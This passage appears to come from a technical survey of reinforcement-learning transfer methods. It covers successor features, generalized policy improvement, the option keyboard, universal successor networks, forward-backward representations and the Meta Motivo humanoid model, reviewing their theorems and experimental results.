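GPI uses the task's weights in every state. *The Option Keyboard* (Barreto, Borsa and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2019) lets the weights change while the agent acts. A higher-level learner picks weights, GPI acts on them until it selects a special "stop" action, and the learner picks again. The name comes from an analogy with a piano, in which each stored skill is a key and each weighted combination is a chord.

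The GPI theorem applies to each chord separately. While the agent uses one chord's weights, it collects at least as much of the weighted sum of features as it would with any one stored skill. This guarantee doesn't extend to the task's actual reward, because the learner has to find a good sequence of chords by trial and error. In return, the actual reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of the features.

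One test problem shows why this is useful. An agent has to keep two nutrients within healthy limits, so what it should eat depends on what it has already eaten, and no fixed weights describe the goal. With one stored skill per nutrient, the agent could choose among eight combinations of wanting, avoiding and ignoring each nutrient. It did well even when the two skills were of little use by themselves.

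The designers had to supply suitable skills. *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation* (2021) replaces handcrafted skills with skills the agent derives from its own successor representation, but does not establish which skills would be enough for every task. *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard* (Alegre, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) establishes this for tasks whose rewards are weighted sums of features.

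In this version, a "meta-policy" takes the state and the task as input and outputs the weights for GPI to use at that step. The algorithm starts with one stored policy and trains the meta-policy on a growing set of corner weights. It then checks whether any single action would improve on the trained meta-policy's action. If so, no weights could have produced that better action with the current stored policies, and the algorithm learns a new policy for that task. It also deletes policies that have become redundant.

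Alegre and colleagues prove that the result is optimal for every non-negative weighting and that the library is never larger than the convex coverage set. The proof assumes that the agent learns each stored policy perfectly and that training finds an optimal meta-policy whenever one exists. The library is as large as the convex coverage set only if no task's best policy can be built by combining the best policies for other tasks, for example when each best policy leads down a separate corridor.

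In the apples-and-berries example, the algorithm can stop at one stored policy. If it starts from equal weights, it learns the mixed-basket policy, which is enough for plain GPI on non-negative weights. The meta-policy can then produce any of the seven plans. At the start, weights of (1, 0) select a, (0, 1) select b and (1, 1) select c, and suitable weights also exist for every action in the later states.

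A small library can still take a lot of training, though. The meta-policy's output weights need not describe the task and may only serve to select an action, so much of the learning can move into the meta-policy. The algorithm keeps training the meta-policy until no new corner weights appear, and the number of corner weights can still grow exponentially. Alegre and colleagues respond that a meta-policy is easier to learn than a policy because it can often output the same weights for many steps in a row.

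Their experiments support this. They gave both methods the same amount of experience, which left theirs only half of it for learning stored policies. In a simulated mining task with three features, their method was close to optimal with two or three stored policies. In a task where a robot arm moves a block, its lead over the 2022 algorithm widened as the number of features rose from two to eight.

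The same library also covers some tasks whose rewards are not weighted sums of the features, provided that in every state the best action is also the best one for *some* weighted sum. For example, an agent may have to collect all items of one type before any of the other. The agent still has to train a meta-policy on such a task, so the transfer isn't zero-shot. Alegre and colleagues give a counterexample with four actions, where the features of the best action lie in the middle of those of the other three. No weighted sum ranks a point in the middle first, so no meta-policy can select that action.

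### Rewards that the features do not express

What happens if an agent uses plain GPI on a reward that its features can't express? Suppose a buyer pays 1 for each fruit and a bonus of 2 for any basket that contains both kinds. No weights reproduce these payments exactly. The agent has to use the weights that come closest, and Barreto and colleagues proved in 2018 how much this can cost:

Q*(s, a) − Q^π(s, a) ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × ( ‖r − rᵢ‖ + minⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖ + ε )

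Here r is the true reward, rᵢ is the weighted sum the agent uses in place of r, and rⱼ is the reward of solved task j. The bars stand for the largest difference at any single step. The first term measures how badly the features fit the task. The other two terms serve the same purpose as in the original transfer bound.

With weights (1, 1), the agent's predicted reward is off by 2 for the mixed basket and correct for everything else. If the discount factor is 0.5, the first term of the bound is then 4 × 2 = 8. Weights of about (1.12, 1.11) spread the error out, to at most 0.74, and reduce the first term to about 3. Regression will not usually find these weights, because it minimizes the average squared error, while the bound depends on the largest error.

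Under the bound, performance declines gradually as the fit gets worse. The bound also allows a simple choice of features, the rewards of the training tasks. Barreto and colleagues show that these rewards can express every task that the original features could, provided that the training tasks are varied enough. Each entry of ψ is then the ordinary action value of one stored policy on one training task.

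A more thorough solution is to store more than totals. Reinke and Alameda-Pineda (2021), in *Successor Feature Representations*, a preprint that appeared in a journal in 2023, record how often each *combination* of features will occur:

ξ^π(s, a, φ) = the discounted sum, over all future steps, of the probability that the features at that step are exactly φ

The value of the policy under any reward function R of the features is then the sum of R(φ) × ξ^π(s, a, φ) over all φ (an integral if the features are continuous). For the plan that takes the mixed basket, ξ is 1 for the empty basket at the first step and 0.5 for the basket (5.5, 5.5) at the next. The buyer pays 13 for that basket, so the plan is worth 6.5. The successor features (2.75, 2.75) don't determine this value, because an agent that picked 2.75 apples now and 5.5 berries a step later would have the same successor features but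 earn no bonus.

Reinke and Alameda-Pineda prove that their learning rule converges to the optimal values under the usual conditions, which include trying every action in every state infinitely often. They also prove a transfer bound for GPI of the same form as the earlier one but without the term for poor fit.

This method requires a larger forecast. When the features take discrete values, it amounts to ordinary successor features with one indicator for each possible combination. The example has eight different baskets, so the agent must forecast eight numbers instead of two. Six features with ten levels each could have a million combinations. The reward must still depend only on the features. If the buyer cares about ripeness and no feature measures it, the agent can't compute what a basket is worth.

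### When the best behaviour changes

All these libraries in a sense address the objection by Lehnert and colleagues that successor features are tied to one policy. Their experiments show how serious the problem is and when it is mild. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid learned one set of successor features while the goal kept moving. When the goal moved by one cell, keeping the old successor features made relearning much faster than starting again.

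When the goal moved from corner to corner, the agent's performance depended on how it explored. If it went back to acting almost at random each time the goal moved, it averaged 34.5 steps per episode, compared with 99.5 for a similar learner without successor features. With a constant exploration rate of 30 per cent, it learned to reach the first corner but then failed to reach the others within the 200-step limit. It solved the task easily when a goal like the first came back.

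GPI handles this failure well. An agent that stores one policy for each corner can switch as soon as it knows the new weights, however different the routes are. The GPI theorem doesn't require the old and new tasks to have similar best policies.

The reply is weaker if the goal moves to an interior cell that none of the four stored routes crosses. The agent in this experiment slips sideways 5 per cent of the time, so its forecasts for that cell are small but not zero. GPI can in principle use such small differences, but errors in the learned values easily hide them. The theorem then guarantees only that the agent will do no worse than policies that hardly ever reach the goal. A coverage set would solve the problem, but it would have to include routes to every part of the grid. With a smaller library, the agent still has to learn the new route, as Lehnert and colleagues said it would.

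## Experiments with chosen features and stored policies

The theorems guarantee that GPI does no worse than its stored policies, but they don't show how much an agent gains when it has to learn its forecasts from experience. Barreto and colleagues measured this gain in two simulated environments and published the results alongside the theorems. In both environments, they chose the features first and then created tasks by changing the weights, as most later researchers have done.

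### Four rooms and 250 tasks

The first environment is a square floor plan with four rooms. The agent starts in one room and must reach a goal in the farthest one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. On the way, the agent can pick up any of 12 objects by passing over them. The objects belong to three classes, each with its own reward between −1 and 1, so the agent should collect some objects and avoid others. Every 20,000 steps, the three rewards change to new random values, which creates a new task. The agent works through 250 tasks, or 5 million steps in total.

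An object gives a reward only once per episode, so the best route depends on which objects are left. With 12 objects there are 4,096 possible combinations, and the value of every position in the building can change from one combination to another. But there are only four features, one for each class of object and one for the goal.

Barreto and colleagues compared their agent with two others. One used Q-learning, a standard method that learns the action values of the best policy for a single task. It started from scratch on every task because it did worse when it kept its old values. The other used probabilistic policy reuse, a method from 2010 that also stores its old policies. It can judge an old policy only by trying it out, so at the start of each episode it picks one to follow for some of the steps, favouring those that have earned more on the current task.

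Over 30 runs, the agent with successor features and GPI earned more than twice the average return of policy reuse, which earned about twice as much as Q-learning. The researchers tried 27 settings for policy reuse and only 9 for their own method, then reported each method's best result, so their method's advantage over policy reuse didn't come from extra tuning.

A more serious worry is that the new agent, unlike the other two, was given the information that rewards were weighted sums of four features. But its lead began to appear in the second task and became clear only in the third. If the extra information were the main reason for its success, it should have been ahead from the first task, so the timing suggests that it was benefiting from what it had stored.

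Barreto and colleagues also ran the agent without GPI, so that it used only the forecasts for its current policy and started each task with the forecasts from the previous one. This version did better than policy reuse early on, but the two eventually earned reward at the same rate. The full agent stayed ahead of both. Successor features alone therefore gave the agent an early advantage, but most of the lasting advantage came from comparing many stored policies.

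### Features learned from the first 20 tasks

In another version of the experiment, the agent learned its own features. It used Q-learning on the first 20 tasks, and the researchers trained a small neural network on the resulting data to predict the rewards of all 20 tasks at once. The network had one shared hidden layer and a separate set of output weights for each task, so the hidden layer had to represent whatever the tasks had in common. The outputs of this layer became the features. Most steps gave no reward, so the researchers discarded three quarters of the zero-reward examples to keep them from dominating the training data.

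From task 21 onwards, the agent used these features to learn successor features in the usual way. It reached good performance faster than the agent with the exact, handcrafted features. Barreto and colleagues suggest this may be because the learned features were active almost everywhere, which gave the agent something to learn from at nearly every step. A handcrafted feature is 1 when the agent touches an object of the right class and 0 otherwise, so the agent goes many steps without anything to predict. Their explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

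The learned features also depended partly on the designers' choice of inputs. The agent's inputs included a detector for each object and a list of the objects it had already picked up, and the exact features can be computed from these. The network had to learn which objects belonged together, but the inputs already identified objects as relevant.

### Reaching for targets it never trained on

The second environment is a simulated robot arm with two joints. The agent has to move the tip of the arm to a target, and the reward at each step is higher the closer the tip is to the target. The agent trained on only 4 of the 12 targets, for 200,000 steps each.

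Here the agent used one neural network for each of the four stored policies. Every step of experience updated all four networks, whichever target the arm was reaching for. For each target, the researchers scored the agent on a scale where 0 is an untrained agent's result and 1 is the average result of DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, after training on that target alone.

When the agent began to train on a target, its score on that target quickly rose to near the best possible. Its scores on the other targets, including the eight it never trained on, also rose. The agent reached unfamiliar targets by combining policies for reaching familiar ones.

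This result is less surprising given the features, which were the distances from the tip of the arm to all 12 targets, including the eight test targets. While the agent practised reaching for one target, it also learned to predict its distance from each of the others. It never practised a policy for reaching the test targets, so the experiment is a good test of GPI. Transfer to a thirteenth target would have been harder, because no weighted sum of the 12 distances gives the exact distance to a new point.

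### A first-person view, with rewards as features

In 2018, Barreto and colleagues made the object-collecting problem much harder. The agent now moves through a three-dimensional room and sees it only as a small image from its own viewpoint. The room contains televisions, balls, hats and balloons, five of each. Whenever the agent picks up an object, another of the same type appears somewhere else. An episode lasts one minute. Four rewards, one for each type of object, define a task.

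Learning the features separately, as in the four-room experiment, was awkward at this scale because it requires the agent either to store huge amounts of data or to throw away the policies it learns in the meantime. Learning features and successor features at the same time was unstable because every change to the features alters what the successor features should predict. The features also depend on the data the agent collects, which depends on its policies.

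The researchers used the rewards of the training tasks as the features. The agent observes these rewards directly, so its forecasts have a fixed target from the beginning. Each of the four training tasks gave a reward of 1 for one type of object and 0 for the others, and the agent stored one policy for each task.

Barreto and colleagues then gave the agent nine new tasks, some with only positive rewards, some with only negative rewards and some with both. In one version of the method, the agent learned only each new task's weights, by regression from the rewards it received. It performed well almost at once, whereas three Q-learning agents, one trained from scratch and two that reused parts of the trained network, needed hundreds of millions of steps. On some tasks, the Q-learning agents eventually caught up with or overtook it.

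A second version also learned a new policy for the current task and added it to the library. It started as well as the first version, kept improving, and beat the other methods on almost all tasks. The researchers recorded which policies GPI chose during learning. When all rewards were positive, it soon settled on the four old policies and kept switching among them. When some rewards were negative, it eventually used mostly the new policy, which makes sense because none of the old policies had been trained on a task with anything to avoid. Even so, the old policies alone did well on tasks with negative rewards, in some cases considerably better than the Q-learning agents.

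In 2020, Barreto, Hou and colleagues developed the regression idea further in *Fast Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Policy Updates*. If the reward of a new task is close to a weighted sum of the rewards of earlier tasks, they reduce the problem to linear regression. If it isn't, the agent can still use its stored policies to act in the environment while it learns. They found that both strategies greatly reduced the data the agent needed.

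### One network for a whole family of policies

In all these experiments the agent had a separate forecast for each stored policy, so it learned nothing about policies between the stored ones, even if they all vary smoothly with the weights. Schaul and colleagues introduced an alternative in 2015, the universal value function. It is a single network that takes the state and a description of the task as inputs and estimates the action values of the best policy for that task. After training on some tasks, the network can interpolate to new ones.

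Whether interpolation works depends on the shape of the function. *Universal Successor Features Approximators* (Borsa, Barreto and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a single state, where the agent can either take a reward *w* and stop or wait forever and receive nothing. The best achievable value is *w* if *w* is positive and 0 otherwise, with a sharp bend at zero. A network that has seen only three values of *w* will probably get the bend wrong. GPI needs only two stored policies, one that takes the reward and one that waits, to be exactly right for every *w*.

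To get both kinds of generalization, Borsa and colleagues train one network to predict the successor features of many policies:

ψ(s, a, z) = the successor features of action *a* in state *s* under the policy with code *z*

The code *z* is itself a list of task weights, and it stands for the best policy for those weights. The value of that policy on a task w is then

Q(s, a, w, z) = ψ(s, a, z)·w

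A universal value function takes a single set of weights as input, which specifies both the task and the policy. Here the task and the policy are specified separately, so the agent can estimate how well the best policy for one task would do on another.

In the 3D room, the network turns the images and the agent's previous actions into a summary of the situation, and a smaller network processes *z*. The last layers combine the two outputs to forecast all four features for every action. Because *z* enters so late, the agent needs to process each image only once and can then make forecasts for many policies with little extra computation.

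The agent trains on one task w at a time. It draws a set of policy codes at random, 30 in the 3D experiment, from a normal distribution centred on w. It therefore learns about the best policy for the current task and policies for similar tasks.

**Training target.** After each step, the network's forecast for every sampled code moves towards

φ + γψ(s′, a′, z), where a′ is the action that maximizes ψ(s′, a′, z)·z

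This is the usual Bellman target, with the next action chosen by the policy that *z* stands for. (In practice, Borsa and colleagues use a version that looks several steps ahead.) The task *w* doesn't appear in the target and affects only how the agent behaves, and so which data it collects.

In the apples-and-berries example, one step with action a at the start moves the forecast for code (1, 0) towards (3.5, 0) and the forecast for code (0, 1) towards (3, 2).

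To act on a new task, the agent picks a set of candidate codes and applies GPI to them. If the only candidate is the new task's own weights, the network works like a universal value function. If the candidates are the training tasks, the result is ordinary GPI with a library. The agent can also use both sets together or any other codes, including ones for tasks it has never attempted.

### What the universal network gained

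Borsa and colleagues first tested the method on a problem in which a traveller arrives in a new city and wants some mixture of coffee and food. The traveller can go straight to the best coffee shop or the best restaurant. Five other places serve both in various proportions, but finding them requires research, which carries a small penalty. In one training task the traveller wants only coffee, and in the other only food.

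Ordinary GPI fails here even with exact forecasts. Both stored policies would go to the coffee shop or the restaurant even after doing the research, so the research never seems worthwhile. For a traveller who wants both equally, with weights of (0.71, 0.71), the coffee shop and the restaurant are each worth 0.71. The best of the mixed places is worth 1, or 0.93 after subtracting the effort of finding it. GPI missed the mixed basket for the same reason.

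The universal network trained on the same two tasks, but with policy codes drawn from the whole range of preferences. It quickly came close to the best possible return on about 50 new mixtures, and clearly beat both ordinary GPI and a universal value function. It did well whether the candidates were just the new task's own code or five random codes. With random codes, it sometimes found the best plan even when its forecasts for the task's own code were still poor, because one of the other policies happened to be good enough.

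The results in the 3D room are more mixed. The agent trained on the four single-object tasks and then attempted new ones without further learning. It did considerably better than two standard universal value functions with similar networks, even when the only policy it considered was the one given by the new task's own code. Much of this advantage probably comes from the form of the network, since the standard versions could not use the fact that rewards are weighted sums.

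The universal network did little or no better than ordinary GPI. Using the four training policies as candidates worked better than using the new task's code. Adding that code to the four sometimes made results worse, especially when some rewards were negative, probably because GPI tends to pick overestimated values and an extra, poorly learned forecast worsens this. When Borsa and colleagues drew the codes from a wider distribution during training, the new task's code worked almost as well as the four training policies, but they ran this comparison only three times.

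The universal network helps most when the agent needs many policies that vary smoothly with the weights, as in the traveller's case. In the 3D room, four policies covered most of what the agent had to do.

### More stable learning

Two papers from 2026 address weaknesses that all these methods share. The first concerns the learning rule, which treats the target as fixed when the agent moves a forecast towards it. But the target includes the same network's forecast for the next state, so each update also shifts the target. With neural networks, this can make the forecasts oscillate or grow without limit. This especially harms GPI, which relies on old forecasts being accurate.

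Shrirao, Priyadarshi and Diddigi (2026), in *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, instead adjust the network to reduce the squared difference between forecast and target, accounting for how each adjustment affects both. They prove that this procedure converges under standard conditions, but only for versions that switch among tasks at random. The proof does not cover the version that did best in their experiments, which learns the tasks one after another.

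The new rule has a known drawback when transitions are random. Suppose an action leads with equal probability to a state where the forecast is 0 or to one where it is 2. Ignoring discounting and immediate features, the correct forecast for the action is 1, which differs from each outcome by 1. The learning rule includes this difference in the error it minimizes, partly by distorting the forecasts for the two next states. Shrirao and colleagues reduce the problem by averaging the target over N samples of the next state, which divides the false error by N.

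They compared the new rule with the usual one in five environments. After training on every task, the agents returned to all of them for a final test:

| Environment | Usual rule | Full-gradient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 0.41 | 3.38 |
| Robot arm | 38.68 | 71.71 |
| Small maze | 23.82 | 29.54 |
| Medium maze | 21.00 | 27.10 |
| Large maze | 19.54 | 27.24 |

For the robot arm, the two agents earned almost the same reward during training, about 84,000 and 85,000. Their performance differed when they returned to earlier tasks, which fits the explanation that the usual rule leaves the stored forecasts inaccurate. The remaining error in the forecasts was also between 5 and 46 times smaller with the new rule.

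These are large gains, but each number averages only three runs, and Shrirao and colleagues list a single learning rate for all methods. The usual rule might have done better with its own tuning, as in the 2017 experiments. The four-room numbers can't be compared with the 2017 ones because this version is a grid with six tasks.

When the agent's action was sometimes replaced by a random one, averaging over five sampled next states helped further. With a 20 per cent chance of a random action, averaging raised the final return from 2.92 to 3.79 in the four rooms and from 57.5 to 69.3 for the robot arm. For the arm, the researchers got the five samples by repeating the same step in the simulator, which isn't possible with a physical robot.

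### Dynamics that change as well

In the second paper, Nikulski and colleagues drop the assumption that only the reward changes. They also give the universal network a description of the dynamics, such as how slippery the floor is. For each action, the network outputs a table with a row for each component of the dynamics and a column for each feature. The agent multiplies this table by the new task's dynamics weights and reward weights to get the action's value.

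The researchers tested this on a grid of three rows and four columns. One exit gives a reward of 1, another gives a reward of −1, and every step carries a penalty. The agent sometimes slips sideways. When it slips often, it should take a longer route that avoids the area near the bad exit. When the step penalty is very large, it should leave by the nearest exit, even if that is the bad one. The agent trained on four combinations of slipperiness and step penalty. The researchers then tested it on 620 combinations, giving it the correct weights each time.

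Averaged over five runs, the agent chose the best action in 93.6 per cent of states, compared with 86.7 per cent for the universal network of Borsa and colleagues after the same training. The average error in the agent's value estimates was 0.063, about half the older network's 0.131. The older network has no input for slipperiness, so it learned a compromise between its training environments, and its estimates were most accurate when the floor's slipperiness was close to the training average.

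A version trained with different levels of slipperiness but only one step cost chose the best action in 91.3 per cent of states, although its value estimates were the worst of all. An agent can therefore misjudge how good its options are and still rank them correctly. The agent has a choice to make in only nine cells of the grid, so the gap between 93.6 and 86.7 per cent amounts to less than one cell. The experiment shows that the method works in principle, but larger environments may be much harder, especially if the agent has to learn the features of the dynamics itself.

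### Tasks chosen to fit the features

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers built the tasks so that the features could express the rewards. Barreto and colleagues say that in the four rooms they knew a useful decomposition of the reward existed and gave it to the agent, either directly or through inputs from which the agent could recover it. In the 3D room, a task is a list of four weights. Good results therefore show that an agent can learn the forecasts, find the weights and choose well among its policies, but not that the rewards people care about are weighted sums of a few features that somebody can list in advance.

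Some of the experiments tested what happens when the fit is imperfect. In the four rooms, Barreto and colleagues added random noise to the features and six classes of worthless objects that the agent had to predict too. Each change lowered the return, and together they lowered it by roughly the sum of their separate effects, but performance declined gradually.

One experiment in the 3D room replaced the four training tasks with a set that could express only rewards in which hats and balloons were worth the same, then tested the agent on tasks in which their values differed. Performance fell on some tasks but remained good overall. This agrees with the 2018 bound, under which the possible loss grows with the error in the reward. However, the mismatch was mild, because the agent still had a feature for the right kind of event and was wrong only about how to divide the reward between the two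 types of object.

Even when the features fit the rewards perfectly, transfer also depends on the stored policies. Barreto and colleagues point out that if every training task in the 3D room had a *negative* reward for one type of object, the features could express exactly the same rewards as before, but the best policy for every training task would be to stand still. Those policies would be little help to an agent that has to collect hats. The researchers avoided this by choosing training tasks in which the agent had to go and get objects.

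A harder test would use rewards written by someone who did not know the features. For example, that person might want the agent to collect no more than three televisions, a preference that no fixed weights on the four object counts can express.

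## Experiments with features learned without rewards

When nobody can list the features in advance, an agent has to learn its own. It can first study the environment without rewards and learn features general enough for any reward it is given later. It then converts that reward into a code, a short list of numbers, which a single network turns into behaviour. The agent therefore doesn't need a library of separately stored policies.

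### The successor measure

Dayan's successor representation needs a finite set of states. For continuous states, such as the joint angles of a robot, the successor measure counts visits to regions instead:

M^π(s, a, X) = Σₜ γᵗ × the probability that the agent is in region X at step t

Here the agent takes action *a* in state *s* at step 0 and follows π afterwards. X can be any set of state-action pairs. To get the policy's value under a reward function, the agent multiplies the measure of each small region by the reward there and adds up the results. Multiplying by features instead of rewards gives successor features, so the successor measure determines them for every choice of features.

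That is far too much to store directly. *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards* (Touati and Ollivier, 2021) proposes a compact approximation, the forward-backward representation.

### One forward and one backward network

Let x be any state-action pair that the agent might reach later, and let ρ(x) be how common x is in the training data. Touati and Ollivier approximate the successor measure by

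M^π_z(s, a, x) ≈ F(s, a, z)·B(x) × ρ(x)

F and B are neural networks that each output a list of d numbers. The forward network F describes where the agent will go from its current state, and the backward network B describes how the agent gets to a state x. If the dot product F·B is large, the agent is likely to reach x.

The code z is also a list of d numbers and selects one policy from a whole family:

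π_z(s) = the action a that maximizes F(s, a, z)·z

This definition is circular because F predicts what the policy π_z will do, and π_z depends on F. Training therefore has to find a pair of networks for which both equations hold.

In each update, the agent draws a random code z, takes a recorded step from (s, a) to s′, and draws an unrelated pair x from the same records. It then adjusts the networks to reduce

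E[ ( F(s, a, z)·B(x) − γF(s′, π_z(s′), z)·B(x) )² ] − 2E[ F(s, a, z)·B(s, a) ]

The first term comes from the Bellman equation. The expected number of future visits to x should be γ times what it is from the next state, except that the agent's present pair also counts as one visit to itself. The second term supplies this exception by raising the forecast for (s, a). (For stability, the part of the first term with γ uses slowly updated copies of the networks, which the update itself doesn't change.)

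This loss does not include a reward. The agent learns from every step, because each step shows it which state comes next, whereas an ordinary agent that gets a reward only at a goal can go thousands of steps without learning anything. Doubling F and halving B would leave their product unchanged, so Touati and Ollivier add a penalty that keeps B at a fixed scale.

### From a reward to a policy

When a reward function r arrives, the agent computes its code as an average over the training data:

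z_r = E[ r(x)B(x) ]

If it knows the reward only from examples, it averages over those. To reach a single goal, it can use B(goal) directly.

The policy for this code is optimal if the factorization is exact. By the definition of the successor measure, the value of any policy π_z under r is the sum of M^π_z(s, a, x) × r(x) over all x. Replacing M with its factors gives F(s, a, z)·E[ r(x)B(x) ], which is F(s, a, z)·z_r. When z = z_r, this value is F(s, a, z_r)·z_r, and the policy with code z_r chooses the action that maximizes it in every state. The policy is therefore greedy with respect to its own values, and so optimal.

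The apples-and-berries example has eight state-action pairs, not counting the end. In the simplest exact factorization, the code z_r lists the eight rewards, one for each pair. F(s, a, z_r) then lists the discounted visits to each pair under the best policy for those rewards. With weights (1, 1), the entry in z_r for the mixed basket is 11. If the agent takes c at the start, it visits that basket one step later, which counts as 0.5 visits. It therefore values c at 5.5 and finds the plan that GPI missed with the apple and berry policies. This factorization also handles the buyer's bonus for mixed baskets, because the bonus changes only that entry in z_r.

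GPI compares all stored policies before every action. A forward-backward agent considers only the policy whose code matches the reward, so its computation per action does not grow with the number of behaviours it has learned. This meets the strict standard for zero-shot transfer that Di Ventura and colleagues propose.

In return, the agent gives up GPI's guarantee that, apart from the effect of value errors, it will do no worse than any stored policy. If F is inaccurate for the code z_r, the agent has no other policy to use instead. It could compare several policies again by applying GPI to a set of codes, as Borsa and colleagues did with their universal network.

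Touati and Ollivier prove a different guarantee. If the error in F·B is at most ε on average over the data, from every starting pair, the policy falls short of the best possible one by at most

3ε × rmax/(1 − γ)

where rmax is the largest reward in absolute value. Unlike the GPI theorem, this compares the agent with the optimum. But ε includes everything that a code of limited length can't represent, so it may not be small.

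### What a short code leaves out

Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) prove in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* that an exact factorization needs at least as many numbers in the code as there are state-action pairs, so a continuous environment would need infinitely many. With a shorter code, the error in the estimated optimal values is arbitrarily large for some rewards, even with a bigger neural network.

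Forward-backward representations therefore share some of the limits of successor features. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2022), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, show that F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B. With d numbers in the code, the policies are exactly optimal only for rewards that are weighted sums of the d outputs of B. The difference is that training chooses these features to fit the environment's long-term dynamics.

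This may still be enough for many tasks, because a few good features can cover many goals. On a ring of n positions, for example, an agent could use one feature for each position, but two features, the sine and cosine of the position's angle, are enough to give it the optimal route to any goal.

Touati and Ollivier varied d to find out what gets lost. In a maze with four rooms, an agent with d = 25 often stopped right next to its goal, and its values were spread over the surrounding area. With d = 75, the values were much sharper. The factorization tends to keep large-scale patterns, such as which room a place is in, and to blur small ones. The agent treats any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with B as zero.

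In these first experiments, the method with a long enough code matched agents built specifically for reaching goals, both in two mazes and with a simulated robot arm. In the video game *Ms. Pacman*, where the agent saw only the screen and had to reach any of 148 positions while avoiding monsters, it learned faster than the specialized agent.

Unlike those agents, it could also avoid certain places on the way to a goal, which the researchers achieved by subtracting a multiple of those places' codes from the goal's code. When they added the codes of two goals, it went to the nearer one, which the other agents also couldn't do.

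In *Ms. Pacman*, the researchers gave B only the position on the screen, while F still received the full image. The agent could then handle any reward that is a function of position, linear or not, without forecasting everything else on the screen. This again requires some judgement from the designer, who must say which variables matter but not how the reward depends on them.

### Ten other ways to find features

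An agent could also use a separate method to learn features without rewards, and then train ordinary successor features on them. In 2022, Touati and colleagues compared ten such methods with forward-backward representations. All the successor-feature agents used a universal network of the kind Borsa and colleagues had introduced.

The tests used three simulated bodies (Walker, Cheetah and Quadruped), with four tasks each, such as standing, running and jumping, and a maze with 20 goals. The agents never acted in these environments during training, but learned from fixed datasets that three exploration algorithms had collected. Most codes had 50 numbers. For the tasks with bodies, the agents received 10,000 examples of rewards.

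The researchers compared forward-backward representations with TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous control, which they trained separately on each task with the same records and the true rewards. Forward-backward representations reached 81 per cent of TD3's score on average across all tasks and sets of records, and 85 per cent on the best set.

Only one of the other methods did consistently well, averaging 74 per cent. It learns Laplacian features, which change little from one step to the next but vary as much as possible across the whole environment. The sine and cosine on the ring are an example. The other nine methods did well in some environments and badly in others. They included methods whose features compress the state, predict the next state, or come from a random network. The random network's features did surprisingly well on Quadruped.

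In the maze, a good description of the state was a bad set of features. The state was the agent's position (x, y), so methods that try to compress the state had nothing to improve. But a weighted sum of x and y always increases in one direction, so it can reward the agent for moving towards a wall or corner, not for reaching a place in the middle.

Learning the features and the successor features together can lead to collapse. If all the features are zero, their successor features are also zero and the Bellman equation holds exactly, so an agent trained only to make its features predictable can learn this useless solution. Forward-backward training excludes it because the second term of the loss decreases when the networks predict the state-action pairs that the agent visits.

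None of the methods can make up for missing data. On one of the three datasets, even TD3 did badly on every Quadruped task, although it had access to the rewards. All the environments were deterministic, and Touati and colleagues warn that the ranking of the methods could change in other environments.

### Training that may not settle

Zheng and colleagues also object that the usual proof that value learning converges doesn't apply to forward-backward updates, though the updates might still converge. The proof relies on each update bringing any two sets of estimates closer together. They show that forward-backward updates lack this property, because every change to F changes the policies that F is supposed to forecast.

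They checked this in an environment with three states and three actions, small enough to compute the correct answers. After 100,000 updates, the average error in the forecasts was still about 0.04. Adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying all rewards by a positive number, also changed the forecasts slightly. It should not have, because neither operation changes which policy is best.

They propose forecasting only one policy, the one that collected the data. F then no longer depends on z, so the target stays fixed. When a reward arrives, the agent computes the value of every action under the old policy and takes the best one. This is GPI with a library of one, so the earlier guarantee applies again, but only relative to the policy that collected the data. As before, the agent can miss plans that need several departures from that policy.

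In the three-state environment, this version's errors fell below one in a million within 40,000 updates, though it was solving an easier problem. It also did better than ordinary forward-backward training in larger environments, averaging 1.4 times the score over ten domains. The score rose from 246 to 645 on Quadruped and from 271 to 378 on Cheetah, but fell from 400 to 379 on Walker. At least in these benchmarks, stable learning seems to matter more than the ability to represent every optimal policy.

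Neither version did well at moving a cube to a target when it received positions instead of images. They scored 3 and 2, while HILP, a method whose features reflect how many steps apart two states are, scored 30. Zheng and colleagues suspect that rewards that are zero almost everywhere give their method too little information to build a code from.

### Humanoids in simulation

The largest test so far of forward-backward representations is controlling human-like bodies. Researchers call the resulting networks behavioural foundation models because, like a language model, one network handles many tasks, with a code in place of the prompt.

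The dependence on data is much worse for a humanoid, because a body that moves at random falls over and stays down. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) explain that when the data cover too little and the code is short, forward-backward training tends to collapse to a few policies that are useless for the tasks people care about. The features are still informative, unlike when they collapse to zero, but the agent has learned too few ways to behave.

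To address this, the agent collects its own data in the simulator by trying out its policies as it learns, and it also learns to imitate about 29 hours of recorded human movement. The backward network turns each recording into a code by averaging B over its frames. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the recorded movements from those the agent produces when given the same code. The agent then learns to achieve a high value for F(s, a, z)·z while moving in ways that the discriminator classifies as human.

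The researchers at Meta trained a model called Meta Motivo in this way and compared it with agents trained separately for each task:

| Test | Trained for each task | Meta Motivo | Larger Meta Motivo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return on 45 reward functions | 250 | 152 | 180 |
| Target poses reached, out of 50 | 98% | 48% | 66% |
| New movements followed successfully | 94% | 83% | 84% |

The first model thus earned 61 per cent of the specialists' reward, and the larger one, with 288 million parameters, earned 72 per cent. Across all of Tirinzoni and colleagues' measures, the first model averaged 73.4 per cent of the best specialist's score.

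Fifty people also watched clips of Meta Motivo and the specialists. On the reward tasks, they judged the two about equally successful, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83 per cent of cases and the specialist more human-like in 4 per cent. A reward such as "move forward at this speed" doesn't specify how the body should move, and the recordings supply that information. Part of Meta Motivo's shortfall in reward may therefore come from a preference for natural movement rather than from poor forecasts.

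Acting on a code is also fast. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds to process a reward and act for 300 steps. A planner with access to the true simulator earned about 18 per cent more reward, but took at least half an hour.

Tirinzoni and colleagues also trained an ordinary forward-backward model on all 30 million steps that their agent had collected, with no human recordings to guide it. This model did substantially worse than their agent, so the agent needs guidance about which behaviours to learn as well as data that cover them.

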